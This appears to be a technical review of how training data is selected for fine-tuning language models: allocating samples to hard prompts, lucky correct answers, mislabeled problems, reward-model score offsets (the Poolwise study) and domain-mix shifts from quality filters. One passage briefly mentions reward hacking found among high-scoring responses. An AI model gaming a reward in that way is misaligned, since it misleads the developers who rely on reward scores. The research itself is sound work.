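Their aim was to make the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's weights, as accurate as possible. When few responses to a prompt pass the check, the estimate of that prompt's contribution is noisy. If prompt i gets nᵢ samples, has success rate pᵢ, and its correct responses have a typical gradient size Gᵢ, the noise it adds is at most Gᵢ²/(pᵢnᵢ). Minimizing the total for a fixed budget gives

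nᵢ ∝ Gᵢ / √pᵢ.

Yao and colleagues' rule gives the 10% problem three times as many samples as the 90% problem if their gradients are of equal size. DART-Math's Uniform rule would give it nine times as many. Yao and colleagues' allocation is milder because it uses extra samples to make a hard prompt's contribution more reliable, not larger. Their derivation gives every prompt the same weight in training however many of its responses pass, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning each extra response adds to its prompt's weight.

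The formula is flawed because the number of samples grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero, even though some of those prompts are beyond the model and others have a wrong reference answer. Yao and colleagues therefore replaced √pᵢ with √(pᵢ + α/pᵢ^(β−1)), where α and β control how sharply the method cuts samples at very low success rates. With α = 0.001 and β = 2, a problem with a 10% success rate still gets almost three times as many samples as one with 90%, but a problem with a 0.1% success rate gets slightly fewer than the 90% problem.

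The method first has to estimate each prompt's success rate from a trial batch. If the model solves a prompt 10% of the time, all eight responses in a trial batch of eight will fail 43% of the time, making the prompt look impossible. Yao and colleagues noticed that larger trial batches shifted the budget toward harder prompts, probably because more of those prompts had been solved at least once.

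On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the new allocation averaged 39.6% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for RAFT++, an updated version of RAFT. On a 7-billion-parameter model, both methods averaged about 49.1%. As with DART-Math, the smaller, weaker model gained more in accuracy. On that model, the new allocation also needed a quarter to half as many update steps as RAFT++.

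*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler schedule for mathematics data, with rounds of 2, 10 and 100 samples per problem, so that harder problems get far more attempts. If only unsolved problems went on to the next round, a problem with a 90% success rate would take 2.1 samples on average, and one with a 10% success rate would take about 38. Such a schedule finds a first solution with few samples, but DART-Math's results suggest that one solution may not be enough.

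### Whether current reasoning models need the hard problems

DART-Math dates from 2024, when models wrote fairly short solutions. Developers now often use long chain-of-thought distillation, in which a model learns from another model's extended reasoning. The strongest evidence against extra sampling on hard prompts in this setting comes from *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They selected problems that the model could already solve at least seven times in eight before training, which left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. Training on many solutions to these easy problems improved the models about as much as training on solutions to 3,000 random problems.

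They also held the number of sampled responses at about 64,000 and varied how many problems these covered, from 500 problems with 128 responses each to 16,000 with four each. Accuracy barely changed. So a dataset that misses thousands of problems isn't necessarily worse, although these 500 problems were chosen at random, not for being easy.

Their most surprising result was that training on incorrect solutions worked almost as well as training on correct ones. They drew 16 responses to each of 3,000 problems and trained separate models on the 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect responses. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on incorrect responses were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. Their explanation is that the training mainly teaches a way of working through problems, which a solution can demonstrate despite an arithmetic slip. But because every problem got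 the same number of attempts, the correct responses came disproportionately from easy problems and the incorrect ones from hard problems. Some of the benefit of training on harder problems could have offset the harm of wrong answers, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

These findings need not contradict DART-Math. Its gains were smaller on a model with extensive mathematical pretraining, and the Qwen3 models may be in the same position. A model that has the knowledge but not the habit of careful reasoning can learn that habit from easy problems, while a model that lacks the techniques for hard problems may need examples that use them.

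Evidence in the wider literature is mixed on whether harder problems make better training data. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite work that favors harder and more varied problems, a study in which reasoning length mattered more than problem difficulty, and methods that drop the hardest examples to concentrate training on moderate ones. They also warn that many such findings are correlational, since longer reasoning usually comes with harder problems and more training text.

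Reinforcement learning offers a more specific reason to prefer moderate difficulty. Common algorithms such as GRPO compare each response with the others to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its responses get the same reward. *SwS* (2025) keeps problems with success rates between 25% and 75%, and for stability also excludes any with a single correct or single incorrect response. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) extends Yao and colleagues' analysis and finds that subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the best allocation of samples. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't compare responses to the same prompt, so one correct response among a hundred is still a usable example.

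### Getting more from each attempt

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, finding solutions by drawing more responses takes a lot of compute. Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, instead restart the model partway through its best existing attempt. Suppose a solution depends on two insights, each of which the model finds 10% of the time. A fresh attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but one that starts after the first insight succeeds 10% of the time.

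They applied restarts to reinforcement learning on code, along with a filter that removes prompts whose responses all earn similar rewards. In a controlled test on 500 APPS problems, ordinary GRPO scored 18.0%, restarts alone 19.0%, the filter alone 19.3% and the combination 20.7%. Restarting requires at least one fairly successful attempt. For problems the model has never solved, *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) has a stronger model use the verified solution as a template for new problems that require the same reasoning but are within the weaker model's reach.

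Another shortcut is to show the model the answer and ask for a solution that leads to it. Singh and colleagues and Yao and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this often produced faulty reasoning with the right answer. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tried to prevent this with a method called PACE. It draws two attempts from the model. If both fail, it shows the model a failed attempt and the correct answer, and the model writes a correction. PACE then deletes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the model can recover the answer from the remaining steps.

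On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PACE averaged 22.2% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.7% for drawing 16 samples per problem, and took about a fifth of the processing time. On Qwen3-4B the results were nearly equal. However, PACE trains the model to prefer each correction to the failed attempt. When Rao and colleagues instead fine-tuned on the corrections, accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the untrained model's 17.9%. A developer therefore can't assume that corrected attempts will work in place of successful samples for supervised fine-tuning.

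### Right answers from faulty reasoning

The main objection to heavy sampling is that a correctness check may pass a solution that reached the right answer by luck. Let a be the chance that an attempt is sound and e the chance that an unsound attempt passes anyway. The share of passing responses that are unsound is

(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

With e = 2%, lucky answers make up 0.2% of passing responses when 90% of attempts are sound, 15% when 10% are, and 66% when only 1% are. Drawing more responses to hard problems does not raise this share for any given problem, but it does fill more of the training set with responses to the hardest problems, which have the highest share of lucky answers.

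Rao and colleagues found that passing responses were more often wrong on problems that took more attempts. They grouped problems by the number of attempts the model needed to produce both a passing and a failing response, then had human experts read a sample of the passing ones. The experts judged 28% of them incorrect where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Language model judges gave much lower figures, with one rising from 11.8% to 24.4% and another from 6.7% to 12.6%, so using such a judge as a filter would miss many of the errors. DART-Math allowed thousands of attempts per problem and checked only final answers, as do its benchmarks, so its gains show that the data helped but not that the reasoning was sound.

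It is less clear how much this harms training. The near-equal results from incorrect solutions suggest that a model learning to reason at length can tolerate many errors. In reinforcement learning, *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct responses across several models. These responses helped the model improve quickly at first but later held it back, because they earned the same reward as sound ones. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise argues that such responses may limit methods in which a model learns from its own output. The risk therefore seems lower for a single round of distillation than for a model that repeatedly trains on its own correct answers with flawed reasoning. This could also change how losing hard problems affects training over several rounds.

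### Mislabeled problems

A wrong reference answer makes an ordinary problem look extremely hard. Correct responses fail the check, and only responses that match the wrong answer can pass. The fail rate therefore approaches 100%, and Prop2Diff assigns the problem its highest target.

As a developer keeps sampling on unsolved problems, a growing share of those that remain are mislabeled. Suppose 10% of the problems in a dataset have a success rate of 10%, another 2% are mislabeled and never pass, and the model solves the rest easily. After ten attempts at each problem, about 36% of the unsolved ones are mislabeled. After 40 attempts, 93% are, because the model has solved nearly all the hard but correctly labeled problems. A cap on attempts, or a formula such as Yao and colleagues' that reduces sampling at very low success rates, keeps the developer from spending most of the samples on bad labels.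 A person can also review the unsolved problems, starting with those where most attempts give the same answer and it differs from the reference.

Rao and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing 20% of the reference answers with 0. The model found a response matching a corrupted label 28.1% of the time with 16 samples per problem, compared with 4.3% with two. Yet after four rounds of training, accuracy was higher with 16 samples (19.1%) than with two (12.7%). With the original labels, accuracy was 20.7% with 16 samples and 21.7% with two. A model is also more likely to reach 0 by accident than to reproduce most real labeling errors. These results justify checking the labels of hard problems, but they don't show that fewer samples are always safer.

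### Using a reward model to define success

Creative writing and most other open-ended tasks have no correctness check. A developer could instead count a response as a success if its reward score passes a threshold, and keep sampling until every prompt has enough successes. This would even out the mix, as a quota by domain does, but which prompts count as hard would then depend on the reward model's scale.

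In the earlier bell-curve example, with the cut-off that keeps 30% of the pool, drawing more than three times as many responses in domain B as in domain A would give the two domains equal numbers of examples. The extra sampling is worthwhile if it finds responses in B that are as good as those in A. If the gap in scores is only an offset, the extra sampling holds B to a stricter standard for no reason, and may also select more of the reward hacking that Shen and colleagues found at high scores.

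## Whether score gaps between prompts reflect quality

When the responses to one prompt score two points higher than the responses to another, a pooled threshold counts the gap as a difference in quality, while per-prompt ranking ignores it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski built their Poolwise test to find out which method selects better responses. Their results mostly favor counting the gaps. But the gaps look largely arbitrary on one dataset, and the study tested gaps between prompts, not between domains.

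### How Poolwise tests a scorer

Poolwise starts with a pool of responses that already have quality labels, such as human ratings. It ranks the whole pool by the scorer's scores, selects the top 30%, and reports their average label. It also reports how often the scorer correctly orders two responses to the same prompt.

Most benchmarks measure only how well a reward model compares responses to the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mainly measures how often the model gives its highest score to the one correct response out of four. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change this result, and the same is true of the original RewardBench.

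Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used three pools.

| Pool | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Responses kept | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 378 | 4 | 454 of 1,512 | Human rating of helpfulness, 0 to 4 |
| RoSE (news summaries) | 500 | 8 | 1,200 of 4,000 | Share of a reference summary's facts covered, 0 to 1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 541 | 6 | 974 of 3,246 | Share of responses that pass an automatic check |

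The main tests used six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, three trained on comparisons between responses and three on ratings of single responses.

To remove the gaps between prompts, the researchers had two small language models write reference responses to each prompt, twelve for HelpSteer and RoSE and six for IFEval. They subtracted the average reward score of a prompt's reference responses from the score of each candidate response to that prompt. This centering keeps the order of responses within each prompt, so any change in the quality of the selected set must come from comparisons between prompts.

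### Larger gaps in scores than in ratings

The strongest evidence against raw scores comes from HelpSteer2, which has two rated responses per prompt. For the six reward models, 34% to 64% of the variation in scores was between prompts, so responses to the same prompt tended to score alike. For the human helpfulness ratings, the figure was about zero, meaning that one response's rating did not help predict the other's.

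The contrast was weaker on HelpSteer, where the figure was 45% to 65% for eighteen scorers and 26% for the human ratings. The human figure is probably too low, because only one annotator rated each response and annotators' errors add variation within prompts. Correcting for this raises it to between 32% and 55%, depending on the estimate of the annotators' reliability.

The two datasets may differ because of how people rated the responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) explains that HelpSteer2's annotators saw both responses to a prompt and rated each one before choosing between them. Someone who sees a good answer next to a poor one may rate them against each other, which would hide differences between prompts. Verbosity ratings fit this explanation because 46% of their variation lay between prompts on HelpSteer, but almost none did on HelpSteer2. Complexity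 ratings do not fit it, since more than 60% of their variation lay between prompts on both datasets. The datasets also used different annotators and sources of responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say they cannot separate these explanations.

They also tested for offsets more directly by scoring the same polite but empty sentence as the reply to every HelpSteer2 prompt. For the three reward models trained on comparisons, this reply tended to score higher on prompts whose real responses scored higher, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.40. For the three trained on ratings, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.18. This is roughly what we would expect if training on comparisons leaves offsets in place and training on ratings removes them. However, one of the rating-trained models had a correlation of 0.37 when the reply was completely blank, so the two groups don't always differ in this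 way. Even with a correlation of 0.40, the reply's score accounts for only about 16% of the variation in prompts' average scores.

### The cost of subtracting prompt averages

On HelpSteer, centering made the selected set worse for all six reward models. It should have improved the set if the score gaps between prompts were mostly arbitrary. Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.83.

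| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating, raw scores | Change after centering | Share of set replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu-3 | comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
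| URM | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

The last three columns show why the average rating fell. The change in average rating equals the share of the set replaced times the difference in rating between the responses added and those removed. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

Centering favors responses that are better than others to the same prompt. It therefore adds the best response to a prompt where most are poor, and removes a typical response to a prompt where most are good. Depending on the reward model, the third of prompts with the best-rated responses lost 29 to 102 of the 454 places in the selection, and the third with the worst-rated responses gained 28 to 91.

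The loss appeared whether the researchers kept 10% of the pool or 70%. It also appeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.10 points) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.22 points) as judges. The loss was generally larger for reward models trained on comparisons than for those trained on ratings, so the comparison-trained models' score levels contained useful information that their training had not required. When using raw scores, the rating-trained models selected slightly better sets, but two of them had been trained on HelpSteer ratings, which may have helped.

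Subtracting only part of the average didn't help either. The researchers chose the best fraction on half the prompts, in steps of 0.1, and applied it to the other half. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was 0.1. They also fitted separate weights for a prompt's average and for a response's distance from it, as in the partial-adjustment formula. This changed the average rating of the selected set by between −0.01 and +0.02, too little to count as an improvement. A predictor that used only prompt-level information, and so gave every response to a prompt the same score, selected sets rated 3.02 to 3.15, well above random selection.

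Some of the loss may come from a poor choice of reference responses. The loss was 0.11 to 0.36 points when centering on six responses from Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.02 to 0.26 points for six from Phi-3.5-mini. The references in the main test were also two to three times as long as the rated responses. A developer with better references might lose less, though none of the sets tested produced a gain.

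#### How far raw scores fall short

Selecting from the HelpSteer pool by human rating would give an average rating of 3.73, about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than selecting by raw reward score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this gap into two parts. They first kept each reward model's ranking within every prompt and calculated the best number of responses to take from each prompt. This would have raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts would then have added only 0.04 to 0.06 points.

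Most of the possible improvement would therefore come from comparing prompts more accurately. Some of it cannot be achieved, because the calculation counts every rating as correct and no scorer could predict one annotator's mistakes. Raw levels can thus be much better than no levels and still put many prompts in the wrong order.

#### The exception: HelpSteer2

Centering had a different effect on HelpSteer2, where the researchers subtracted from each score the score of the other response to the same prompt. The correlation between scores and human ratings rose slightly for four of the six reward models, but the average rating of the selected sets fell by 0.01 to 0.24 points.

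This test is hard to interpret because one response gives a very noisy estimate of the prompt's offset. Subtracting its score removes the offset but brings in that response's quality and scoring error. If the gaps between prompts are entirely arbitrary and the two responses' ratings are unrelated, subtracting improves the correlation only when more than half the variation in scores lies between prompts.

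The results roughly follow this rule. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.35 for Tulu-3, which has 64% of its variation between prompts, and fell from 0.50 to 0.43 for URM, which has 34%. The HelpSteer2 results are therefore compatible with score gaps between prompts being largely arbitrary, even though centering did not improve the selection.

#### Good responses or easy prompts

On RoSE, centering lowered the share of facts covered by up to 0.05 for five of the six reward models and barely changed it for the sixth, ArmoRM. On IFEval, centering lowered the pass rate by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six.

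IFEval also shows why a higher average label need not mean better training data. All six responses passed the check on 218 of its 541 prompts, which gives 1,308 passing responses, and the selected set holds only 974. A scorer could therefore reach a perfect pass rate by selecting only from prompts where all six responses passed. Some of the advantage of raw scores probably comes from favoring such prompts, and centering removes that part.

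The same may be true of HelpSteer, where the prompts with the best-rated responses could be easier. A response to an easy prompt can deserve its high rating and still teach a model little. Poolwise measures whether score levels predict ratings, not whether they predict an example's value for training.

### Training a reward model on the right averages

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ran a controlled experiment on how score levels arise. They trained reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. Let eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ be the difference between the reward score and the human rating of response j, and let bars denote averages over the n responses to a prompt. The usual squared error then splits into two parts:

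(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

The first part concerns differences between responses to the same prompt. The second concerns only the prompt's average.

The researchers trained three versions of each model. One used both parts, with the correct averages. Another used both parts, but with the averages shuffled between prompts. For example, if a prompt with ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 3 receives another prompt's average of 1, its training targets become 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The last version dropped the second part, so nothing in its training fixed the averages. All three otherwise had the same base model, training examples and settings. The results below are for 1,123 new prompts, averaged over five training runs.

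| Model size (parameters) | Prompt averages in training | Average rating of the top 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | none | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | none | 3.20 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the version trained without averages was best at ranking responses within a prompt, but it selected a worse set than the version trained on correct averages. The difference was about 0.1 rating points and had the same sign in every run. A developer who picked a scorer by its within-prompt accuracy would have picked the wrong one for pooled selection.

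The experiment shows that a reward model can learn to predict, from a prompt and its responses, whether people will rate those responses highly on average. It doesn't test whether the ratings are right, because the training and test ratings come from the same collection effort. If annotators were lenient about some topics, the model trained on correct averages would learn that leniency too.

A second version of the experiment avoids part of this problem by training on 6,667 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 and testing on HelpSteer. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on correct averages again selected the best set, with an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.14 for the model trained on shuffled averages and 3.16 for the one trained without averages. A model trained on comparisons with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss selected a set that averaged 3.04. The correct-average model's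 lead over the Bradley–Terry model fell from 0.18 points to 0.02 when the models only had to choose the best of four responses to each prompt, so nearly all the difference between them came from comparing responses across prompts.

A model trained without information about averages still produced useful score levels. When the researchers retrained this model and subtracted its average score for each prompt before selection, the selected set lost 0.16 points.

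### Thresholds, long prompts and topics

As described earlier, a score cut-off set on one half of HelpSteer kept a much larger share of HelpSteer2 for most of the reward models. That would be correct if HelpSteer2 had better responses. For four of the six reward models, the HelpSteer2 responses above the cut-off were rated at least as highly on average as the HelpSteer responses used to set it. For ArmoRM and DPA, they were rated up to 0.13 points lower.

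However, bad responses were more common on HelpSteer2, which the averages don't show. Responses rated below 2 made up 0.4% to 3.1% of the selected set on the original half of HelpSteer and 3.4% to 8.5% on HelpSteer2. Different people rated the two datasets, so stricter raters may explain some of the increase.

Comparing groups of prompts reveals a clearer bias. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split HelpSteer2's 356 single-turn prompts into two halves by length. All 17 scorers in this test scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings differed by only 0.05, which was within the margin of error. For 10 of the 17, the gap in scores was reliably larger than the gap in ratings.

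When the test included multi-turn conversations, which mostly fell into the longer half, the score gap grew to between 0.21 and 0.73 standard deviations, while the gap in human ratings stayed at 0.06. If scores in each half follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.39 would reduce the longer prompts' share of the top 30% from half to about 39%, and a gap of 0.73 would reduce it to about 28%. A single threshold for all prompts could therefore remove many long conversations that people rate about as highly as short ones.

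Topic made less difference, with average scores differing by at most about 0.15 standard deviations. But this comparison is weak evidence about any particular domain. The researchers sorted the prompts into twenty clusters by wording, then divided the clusters into two halves of similar size. Each half mixed topics, so high- and low-scoring topics in the same half would largely cancel out.

### The fine-tuning comparison

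Better-rated selections matter to a developer only if they produce a better model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected 30% of a training pool by raw scores and 30% by centered scores. The two sets shared slightly under half their responses. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO, once by updating all its weights and once by updating far fewer to save computing resources.

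When language model judges compared the models trained on the two sets, they preferred one over the other 51% of the time, which was within the margin of error. Each model also won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the model before training, so training on either set had almost no measurable effect. The results therefore can't show whether the two selection rules are equally good.

The judges were also unreliable. In one version of the test, a judge chose the same response in both orders on only 22% to 27% of prompts, and in the other version on only 8% to 12%. The training sets were small, at 2,449 pairs each, and the test used DPO, which trains on a rejected response as well as a chosen one. A comparison for rejection sampling would need supervised fine-tuning, more data and a training setup that clearly improves the model.

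### Prompt offsets are not domain offsets

None of these experiments tested subtracting each domain's average score from all the scores in that domain, which many developers would consider first. Subtracting each prompt's average removes the gaps between domains, but it also removes every gap between prompts within a domain. The loss on HelpSteer could come entirely from removing the gaps within domains.

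Suppose a pool has three mathematics prompts and three writing prompts. In each domain, the responses to the three prompts have average qualities of 4, 3 and 2, respectively. The scorer measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 1.5 points to every mathematics response. The developer can keep the responses to only two prompts.

| Rule | Prompts kept | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | the two best in mathematics | 3.5 |
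| Prompt averages subtracted | any two, since all six tie | 3.0 on average |
| Domain averages subtracted | the best in each domain | 4.0 |

In this example, centering by prompt does worse than using raw scores, as it did on HelpSteer, while centering by domain does better than both. But centering by domain can also make selection worse. If mathematics responses really are 1.5 points better, subtracting domain averages discards useful information.

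RoSE and IFEval cannot show whether mathematics, code and fiction share a scale, because each contains one kind of task and the researchers selected from each pool separately. Poolwise is therefore weak evidence on that question, though it is good evidence against per-prompt centering when the aim is a highly rated selection.

### Other ways to make scores comparable

#### Training on absolute feedback

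There is reason to expect reward models trained on absolute judgements to score different prompts on the same scale. For this reason, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend using such models to filter fine-tuning data. Their ratings run from 0 to 4, and each value has a stated meaning, so a developer can set a fixed threshold. They say that developers can use Bradley–Terry models only for relative filtering, such as choosing the highest-scoring of ten responses to a prompt.

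For example, their best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to about 2.7, and a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one. The HelpSteer results suggest that "only" is too strong, since selecting by the raw scores of the comparison-trained models in Poolwise produced much better sets than chance.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) obtained absolute feedback without paying annotators, from WildChat conversations in which a user's next message reveals what the user thought of the last response. A language model sorted these messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. After the researchers dropped most of the neutral ones, about 186,000 responses remained, with labels from 1 to 4.

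For each response, WildReward learns to predict the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected label. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. As with models trained on ratings, the training loss penalizes prompt offsets.

To test whether scores were comparable across conversations, Peng and colleagues assembled 948 responses that users had received well or badly. They measured how often a well-received response outscored a badly received one from anywhere in the set. WildReward did clearly better than the comparison-trained reward models. However, WildReward had an advantage because the test labels came from the same website and much the same labeling process as its training data.

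Designing WildReward for comparable scores did not make it better at pooled selection in the independent test on HelpSteer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it selected a set rated 3.24, within the range of the six main reward models, and lost 0.17 points after centering.

User feedback can also introduce group biases. In an initial sample of WildChat, about 82% of follow-up messages gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. People may complain more readily about code that fails to run than about a dull poem, which would lower the labels for code regardless of quality.

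Peng and colleagues found one such bias in refusals, since users often complained when a model rightly declined a harmful request. When they corrected 572 of the resulting labels, the smaller version of WildReward preferred an appropriate refusal 90.4% of the time on a benchmark, compared with 28.5% without the correction.

#### Removing an offset during reinforcement learning

Other researchers treat some gaps as bias to remove. Wang, Shi and colleagues learn an offset associated with the prompt template and subtract it before they train the language model (*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a similar "task/sample bias" and links it to how reward models learn, which is by comparing responses rather than scoring them one at a time.

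These methods need not conflict with the HelpSteer results, because they serve a different purpose. In reinforcement learning, the prompts are given and the model learns which responses to write. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not help with that and can make training less stable. In pooled selection, that amount affects which prompts stay in the training set, so removing it can discard useful information.

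#### Comparing responses to different prompts

A developer could also keep the Bradley–Terry loss and change the comparisons. If people judge whether response y₁ answers prompt x₁ better than response y₂ answers prompt x₂, and they choose the first, the loss becomes

−log σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)).

Adding a prompt offset now changes the score difference by c(x₁) − c(x₂), which does not cancel. The judgements therefore give information about the offsets, although a constant added to every score in the pool would still cancel.

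If people compare mathematics responses only with other mathematics responses, and stories only with other stories, no number of judgements can determine the gap between the two domains. Some comparisons have to be between domains, and estimating the gap to within about 0.1 on the reward scale would take at least 400 of them, because each judgement provides little information. People may also find it hard to say whether a proof answers its prompt better than a story answers its own.

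Ratings on a common scale indirectly compare responses to different prompts, since a 4 on one prompt and a 2 on another imply that the first response is better. The gain from training on correct averages is therefore indirect evidence that explicit comparisons across prompts would help.

### Data that could settle the question for a domain

A developer needs human ratings of responses from both domains to tell whether a score gap between them reflects quality. Suppose mathematics responses average 2.2 on the reward model's scale and writing responses average 0.4. If people rate them equally good on average, the gap comes from bias in the reward model. If people rate the mathematics responses higher by about as much as a 1.8-point gap predicts within a single domain, the gap reflects quality.

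The responses should come from many different prompts. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 200 responses to different prompts in each domain would be enough to estimate the difference between the two averages to within about 0.1 points. Annotators should see each response on its own, in case side-by-side rating hides differences between prompts, as it may have done in HelpSteer2. If two people rated each response, the developer could also separate disagreement between raters from real variation in quality.

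The developer should collect extra ratings near the planned cut-off, because averages alone don't determine which responses to keep. If mathematics responses with a score of 1.5 have an average rating of 2.6 and writing responses with the same score have an average of 3.1, a single cut-off of 1.5 is too lenient for mathematics or too strict for writing. The cause may be an offset or less reliable scores in one domain. In either case, the developer can set separate cut-offs at the scores where expected ratings match.

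The ratings must also mean the same thing in both domains. Automatic checks can show that a program works, but they cannot rate it on the same scale as a short story. Some annotators should therefore rate responses from both domains, using a question that makes sense for each, such as whether the person who wrote the prompt could use the response unchanged.

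## Whether a changed mix of domains weakens the trained model

Counting examples before and after selection can show that a score threshold changed the mix of domains, but it takes a training experiment to show that the change harmed the model. Filtering usually changes the training set's size, average response quality and domain mix all at once, so a fair test would compare two sets of the same size, chosen with the same scores, that differ only in their domain proportions. Few researchers have run that test. Poolwise's fine-tuning comparison matched the size and the scorer but could not detect a difference between its two sets.

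### AlpaGasus and the missing code

Chen, Li and colleagues (*AlpaGasus*, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every response in Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with responses from an older OpenAI model. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 out of 5 and fine-tuned LLaMA models on them. With GPT-4 as the judge, these models beat models trained on all of Alpaca on four sets of test prompts. In a human comparison on 160 prompts, the larger filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

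The filter removed 88.16% of the coding examples, compared with 82.25% of all examples. The smaller filtered model matched or beat the full-data model on 22 of 29 skills but showed no advantage on the other seven, including code generation. Chen and colleagues blamed the filter for the weak coding and concluded that fine-tuning data should stay balanced across categories.

The shift in the mix is small, though too large to be chance. Only 85 of 718 coding examples passed the filter, and about 127 would have passed if it had kept code at the same rate as other examples. Coding's share of the data fell from 1.4% to 0.9%. These counts are rough because the researchers classed an example as coding if it contained the word Python, Java, C++ or C#. That misses programs whose language isn't named, and it would include a question about the island of Java. There is even less evidence that the trained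 model is weak at coding, since the test set used for the skill breakdown has only 218 prompts, an average of seven or eight per skill.

The benchmark results do not show a loss in coding either.

| Benchmark | 7B: random 9,229 | 7B: filtered 9,229 | 7B: all 52,002 | 13B: random 9,229 | 13B: filtered 9,229 | 13B: all 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
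| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 | 44.98 | 46.12 | 47.89 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 | 38.60 | 38.92 | 38.67 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 | 33.40 | 34.40 | 33.84 |

HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, so the scores from the three training sets differ by about one problem. The random sample is the more useful comparison because it is the same size as the filtered set. It would contain about 127 coding examples on average, about 50% more than the filtered set, yet the models trained on it did slightly worse on HumanEval. Filtering lowered the score only on MMLU, and the random sample lowered it even more, so the loss probably came from having less data.

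HumanEval is a narrow test, and most of a model's score on it may come from pretraining, so filtering could still have weakened the model on the coding requests that users make. But *AlpaGasus* is much better evidence that a threshold changes the mix of domains than that the change harms the model.

ChatGPT's coarse scale of half-point steps helps explain the skew. About 30,000 examples scored exactly 4.0, just below the cut-off. If ChatGPT tended to score code slightly lower, much of the code would have missed the cut-off.

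### Tulu, SmolTalk and TuluTalk

Djuhera and colleagues examined how a quality filter changes the mix of domains. In the full Tulu dataset, 36% of examples are mathematics, 25% are information seeking (questions about facts) and 15% are coding. SmolTalk has more editing, brainstorming and other conversational tasks.

For single-turn examples, the score was the reward for the dataset's response minus the reward for a reference model's response to the same prompt. In Tulu, mathematics and coding examples scored almost entirely at or above zero, with peaks between about +1 and +3. Information-seeking scores were centered nearer zero, while advice seeking and creative writing had long tails of very low scores. A reward offset that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction, so it cannot explain these gaps, but weaknesses in the reference model could.

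The quality-only selection described earlier, which kept about 80,000 examples with excellent prompts and high rewards, was much stricter with single-turn responses than with multi-turn conversations. The median cut-off removed half of the single-turn responses with excellent prompts. Multi-turn conversations needed 5 out of 5 from a language model judge, and nearly 90% of them received that score.

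Information seeking fell to 12% of the selected data, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. The prompt grades alone could account for much of this drop. In the full Tulu dataset, 96% of mathematics prompts and 71% of coding prompts were graded excellent, compared with only 34% of information-seeking prompts. Keeping only the excellent prompts, with no reward threshold, would raise mathematics from 36% to about 55% of Tulu and cut information seeking from 25% to about 14%. Coding would rise from 15% to 17%.

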